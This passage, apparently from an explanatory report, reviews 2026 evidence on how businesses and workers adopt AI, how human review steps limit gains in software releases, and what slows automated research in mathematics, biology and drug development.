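Other sources give much higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, whose customers are unlikely to be typical firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these owners, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

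*AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to what they do. Some will be right, such as a roofing company with little paperwork, but others may not know what current agents can do.

### From use to results

Workers are starting to give AI tasks that they once gave to people. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed adults, which Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in July. Twenty per cent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously passed to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task.

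AI did part of a task more often than it did all or most of it. Even in software design, where AI did the most, only 10 per cent of people who did this work said that AI did all or most of it. Workers reported saving time on 37 per cent of tasks where AI did part of the work and 53 per cent of tasks where it did most of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. These figures reflect workers' own impressions, and people may give AI the tasks it is already good at.

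Individual productivity gains from AI have not yet raised many companies' earnings. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. Companies were also using AI in more parts of their business, with tools ranging from chatbots to agents. But the share of respondents who said AI had contributed to their company's earnings had hardly changed in a year.

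*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gains through each stage of software development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

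| What they counted | Output after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. This gap is harder to dismiss than figures for lines of code, which are a poor measure of progress because agents may just write longer programs. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still control, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready.

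They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows it. At that elasticity, the formula given earlier for researchers and chips implies that even unlimited AI output raises the result by only 26 per cent if both inputs are equally important.

Few people use the additional software either. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and has changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which has users waiting for it when it is finished.

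### What slows different kinds of research

Automated researchers would face similar limits outside AI, but the slow step varies from one field to another.

In mathematics, which needs no laboratory work, the main delay is checking. Even after a computer has checked a proof, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, people still have to confirm that it proves the intended theorem and understand the argument. If a specialist needed two days for each of the 700 proofs that OpenAI later released together, the whole set would take one person 1,400 working days, or about six years. Mathematicians can share that work, and they can use a theorem once they trust its Lean statement, long before anyone awards a prize for it.

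AI agents can design a biology experiment in minutes, but the time needed to run it depends on how fast living things grow and age. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, and a study of ageing in mice can take two or three years. If a one-year project consists of three months of reading, planning and analysis and nine months of laboratory work, agents that did the first part instantly would shorten the project only to nine months. Robots could run more experiments at once, but they can't make the cells grow faster.

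Larger gains would have to come from needing fewer experiments. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that very capable AI could reduce the number needed by inventing better tools and methods. He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a speedup of about tenfold. That is bold for biology but small compared with the number of researchers he imagines.

New drugs and vaccines also need trials in people and approval by regulators. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until that December, even with an emergency effort in which companies overlapped steps that normally follow one another. Most drugs take far longer. A trial to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, however quickly the drug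 was designed.

AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better predictions raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines, though each would take as long as before. Clinics can also use AI for work that doesn't depend on trials. In Kent Applied's table, 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than the national average.

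AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine, because its experiments run on chips and researchers don't need a regulator's approval to try a new training method.

### Could automated workers adopt themselves?

Some people expect the slow spread of AI through firms to end once a model can do a whole job. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company much as a new employee working from home would. The company gives it an email account, access to the usual software and a manager. It reads the internal documents, asks colleagues about anything unclear, and starts work. The company avoids the process redesign and staff training that made earlier technologies slow to adopt. The agent can also write any new software needed to connect it to an old accounting system.

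Aschenbrenner thinks many firms could make little use of the weaker models and then automate a lot of work quickly. The Epoch AI survey partly supports this, because the workers who delegate to AI are using it in place of a coworker or contractor. Two thirds of the AI output in that survey needed minor edits at most. Competition could also speed up automation, since a new insurance company staffed mostly by AI agents could take customers from older firms without waiting for them to change.

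The case for slow adoption is that much of a company's work depends on people agreeing with one another. An agent can read every document in a hospital and still not identify which surgeon has to approve a new schedule, because nobody wrote that down. A bank that lets agents approve loans still has to answer to its regulator for their decisions, so it will want a person to review at least some of them. Firms are only starting to prepare for this. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74 per cent of owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) suggests that businesses still experimenting with AI may need basic training most.

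A technology can spread quickly and still take years to raise measured productivity, as computers did. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects* cites national evidence that people have adopted generative AI as fast as they did personal computers in the 1980s. In 1987, after years of heavy investment in computers, the economist Robert Solow pointed out that the gains had not appeared in productivity statistics.

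The evidence so far suggests that organisations still limit how fast new abilities spread, but nearly all of it comes from tools that people supervise. It doesn't show what would happen with an agent reliable enough to need no more checking than a good employee. Demirer and colleagues expect the human bottleneck to ease if agents write better code that needs less review, or take over the later stages themselves. Releases would then start to rise in step with commits.

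Some organisations will change much faster than others. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, while the share of American firms using any AI at all rose by about five percentage points. Anthropic builds the model, employs people who know how to use it and can rewrite its own software around it. Few other employers have those advantages, so a laboratory could be running large numbers of automated researchers while most employers are still working out how to use the previous year's model.
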